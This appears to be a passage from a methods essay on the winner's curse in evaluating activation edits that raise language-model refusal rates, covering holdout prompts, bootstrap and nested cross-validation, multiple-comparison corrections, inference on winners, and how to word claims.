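On hate prompts, one method raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 48.8% to 82.4%. Six points matter less for a gain that large than in close comparisons, such as between two methods that scored 66.6% and 66.2% on medical prompts with Qwen3-8B. They also matter near the 10% cap on benign refusals. After one legal edit, a model refused 9.6% of benign prompts, with a 95% interval reaching 12.5%, so its rate could well exceed 10% on new prompts.

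That calculation assumes that an edit gets the same score every time. When Eswar and colleagues rescored five of their edits for another experiment, the refusal rates changed by 1 to 8 points, even though decoding was deterministic. Four of the five rose, so there is no sign that a lucky run inflated the first scores. But the second run used the same prompts, so it couldn't show whether the edits happened to do unusually well on those prompts.

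Some of the paper's other measurements were not used in the selection. The hate and crime edits on Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 points, from 51% for the unedited model. On SorryBench, a separate collection of 450 harmful questions, models with the crime edits refused 76 to 86% of the relevant questions. Eswar and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that the edits do more than imitate the wording of a refusal. But a model with random rows zeroed refused 84% of the same questions. Choosing the rows carefully made a large difference on the prompts used for selection but almost none on this outside test of crime prompts.

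Davaripour chose a policy from 160 combinations of detector threshold, maximum strength and acceptance rule, then froze it. The validation and held-out scenarios come from different families than the training ones. On the held-out set, the edit changed 2 of the 84 answers it could have changed, which raised the share of STOP answers from 39.6% to 40.6%. Choosing among the 160 policies can't have inflated this result, provided nobody had used the held-out scenarios before.

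It is unclear whether anyone had. Davaripour kept the steering layer from earlier exploratory work on the same model, and developed the final method after earlier experiments with fixed strengths. The paper doesn't state how many experiments there were or which scenarios they used. It says the policy was frozen before "the reported" evaluations, which doesn't rule out unreported ones. The code and saved records are public, so a reviewer could look for them.

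Earlier use of the scenarios could hardly have inflated a one-point gain by much. The lack of a baseline with the same number of attempts is a bigger problem. The edit gets up to five attempts at each answer and keeps only changes to STOP, so a random direction might also change a few close decisions. Davaripour acknowledges that such a baseline would be needed to separate the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of repeated attempts. The evidence that the edit is harmless is also weaker than it looks. None of the 192 answers across 96 scenarios with unrelated tasks changed, but the detector allowed the edit in only 8 of those scenarios.

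### Repairs, starting with the best

The best repair is to freeze the edit and score it on new prompts. This works however many candidates the team tried, and even if the team trained the edit on the old prompts. Eswar and colleagues might not have to write new prompts. They fitted each edit on 64 pairs from the training split, and Kasliwal and colleagues describe 700 training prompts per category in the same collection. If nobody has scored the edits on the other 600 or so, those could serve as a new reporting set. Eswar and colleagues also plan to release all 70 edited models, so someone else could run the test.

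When new prompts aren't available, the team can repeat the whole selection many times on parts of the old ones. Nested cross-validation does this with parts that don't overlap. A whole-procedure bootstrap does it with resamples:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If the prompts come in families, draw whole families.
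2. Repeat the entire selection on this resample and note the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the original 100 prompts from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the reported gain.

The bootstrap imitates the original mistake in a setting where the chosen candidate's score on a second sample is known. But it removes too little of the optimism when the candidates are nearly tied. With 40 useless candidates, luck in the original 100 prompts makes some look better than others, and the bootstrap treats those differences as real, so it estimates only 1/√2, or about 71%, of the optimism. In the invented example, it would subtract 5.3 of the 7.5 false points and leave 2.2.

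*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a resampling correction to language model leaderboards, using resamples smaller than the benchmark (63 prompts for a benchmark of 100). In simulations, the correction reduced the inflation in the winning score, but models half a point apart remained hard to rank.

The resampling has to cover every choice that depended on the prompts. If a developer spent a week adjusting the edit by hand and then compared five final versions, resampling only that last comparison would measure just a small part of the gain that came from luck.

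### Correcting for the number of candidates

A reviewer who knows only the number of candidates can still correct the p-value and the interval. In the invented example, McNemar's test on the 13 newly refused and 2 newly answered prompts gives p = 0.007. Multiplying this p-value by the number of candidates, 40, gives 0.30, so the result is no longer significant.

To correct the interval, the team divides the 5% error rate by 40. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so the interval, which ran from 3.7 to 18.3 points, now runs from −1.0 to 23.0. At least 95% of the time, all 40 intervals built this way contain their true values, so the winner's does too, whichever candidate wins.

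This correction leaves the estimate at 11 points, which is still too high on average. It's also too cautious when the candidates' scores are strongly correlated or one candidate is far ahead. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) similarly criticizes several earlier methods because their intervals don't get narrower when the winner is obvious. It proposes a method that concentrates precision on the winner and its close rivals.

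A large effect can remain large even after a cautious correction. Eswar and colleagues' gain on hate prompts was 33.6 points, and its lower limit is still about 25 points after correcting for 36 candidates and ignoring the pairing.

If the number of candidates is unknown, the reviewer can calculate how many would make the result nonsignificant. Dividing 0.05 by the invented team's unrounded p-value gives 6.8, so the gain stays significant only if the team tried six candidates or fewer. Most developers who tune a layer and a strength would try more than that.

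The other candidates' scores allow a better estimate. A result in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* leads to

corrected gain = average gain + h² × (highest gain − average gain),

where h² is the share of the variation among the measured gains that reflects real differences. Suppose the invented team's 40 gains average 2 points with a standard deviation of 5, and noise alone has a standard deviation of 3.5. Then h² is 1 − 3.5²/5², or about 0.5, and the corrected gain is about 6.6 points. The formula suits candidates whose true gains vary smoothly. It would shrink the score too much if one excellent candidate stood among 39 useless ones.

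### Inference on winners

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals for an option chosen because it scored highest. One of its methods accounts for the winner having had to beat the runner-up. If the winner gained 11 points and the runner-up gained 10, the 11 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the winner would not have been chosen if it had gained less than 10.

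If the candidates are independent and the noise is normal, the winner's score then follows a normal curve with the part below the runner-up's score cut off. The corrected estimate is the true gain that would make a score of 11 the median of this cut-off curve, so it is too high as often as it is too low. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) summarises the interval as the set of true gains that would put 11 between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the curve.

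The result depends heavily on the runner-up. The table applies the method to the invented winner, whose standard error is 3.7 points.

| Runner-up's gain (points) | Corrected estimate (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.8 | 1.9 to 18.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | −40 to 17 |

The method changes the estimate very little when one candidate has a clear lead, but when the lead is only one point, it cuts the estimate to 2.2 points, with an interval too wide to be useful. If the two candidates' noise had a correlation of 0.5, a one-point lead would be less likely to arise by luck, and the estimate would be 7.4 points.

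To avoid very wide intervals, Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method that combines simultaneous intervals for all the candidates, like the corrected interval above, with the conditional calculation. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that the guarantee is weaker, because the interval contains the truth 95% of the time over repeated searches but not necessarily 95% of the time for each particular winner. In simulations for *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, the hybrid intervals were wider than necessary.

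*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that gives shorter intervals than existing methods do. It adds randomness to the choice, so a team would have to plan for it before choosing.

The methods of Andrews and colleagues require every candidate's score, the selection rule, and noise that is roughly normal with a known or estimable covariance. With only 15 discordant prompts, normality is doubtful. A cap on false refusals complicates the calculation, because the winning candidate also had to stay within it.

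Each score also has to be right on average before selection. Bastani and colleagues note that nearly all corrections for the winner's curse need some version of this condition. A refusal rate meets it if the judge is sound, because the rate is the share of prompts refused. If the judge is biased, reanalyzing the same labels won't remove the bias. In Bastani and colleagues' refugee simulation, the false gains remained large even when the evaluation used bootstrapping.

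### When a repair fails

| Repair | Number of candidates unknown | Team trained the edit on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts for the frozen edit | Works | Works |
| Nested cross-validation | Works only if a program can rerun the whole search | Works if every round retrains the edit |
| Whole-procedure bootstrap | Works only if a program can rerun the whole search | Needs retraining, and scoring on the prompts left out of each resample |
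| Correction for the number of candidates | Gives only the number that would overturn the result | Fails |
| Inference on winners | Fails | Fails |

The last two repairs fail for a trained edit because they correct only for choosing among candidates. If every checkpoint of a fine-tune has memorised the prompts, correcting for the number of checkpoints will barely lower the score.

Memorisation also distorts estimates from the ordinary bootstrap. Each resample contains about 63% of the original prompts, so an edit retrained on it has already seen most of the prompts used to score it. Scoring the edit only on the other 37% avoids this.

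### How to word the claim

A team that can't fix the estimate can still describe it accurately. The wordings below go from the narrowest claim to the broadest, and all but the last use the hypothetical team's numbers.

| What the team did | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Counted refusals on the very prompts it wanted to fix | "The edited model refuses 91 of these 100 reported prompts, up from 80." |
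| Chose the edit on the reported prompts and kept no count | "We tried many versions and report the one that scored highest on these prompts. This result is exploratory." |
| Chose the edit on the reported prompts and kept a count | "The best of 40 edits gained 11 points on the prompts we used to choose it. Corrected for 40 comparisons, the 95% interval is −1.0 to 23.0." |
| Opened a locked holdout, and the interval included zero | "On 200 locked prompts, the chosen edit gained 4 points (95% interval −0.8 to 8.8). We have not confirmed a gain." |
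| Opened a locked holdout, and the interval was above zero | "On locked prompts from the same source, the chosen edit increased refusals. We have not tested other kinds of request." |

The first wording needs no correction because it makes no claim about other prompts. The other wordings should include the number of candidates next to the gain, including in the abstract. Eswar and colleagues' abstract omits that each rate is the best of a grid.

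Some researchers will object that exploratory work shouldn't need a holdout. Early experiments are meant to find effects worth studying, and holding out half of a small prompt set makes those effects harder to detect. Eswar and colleagues also don't present their edited models as products and will label them "not for deployment".

The objection is a good reason not to demand a holdout from every study. But readers can't tell an exploratory number from a confirmed one unless the authors label it. Labelling is easy, and some authors already do it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues state in their study of disguised text that they held nothing out.

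Running a holdout test can also take little time, even in early work. Davaripour calls the shutdown study a proof of concept but still tested the frozen policy on separate scenarios. The recorded evaluation took 65 seconds on one graphics card, though writing the scenarios must have taken much longer. A team can reasonably skip this step while deciding what to try next, but it should test on new prompts before it releases the edit or claims that its method beats another.
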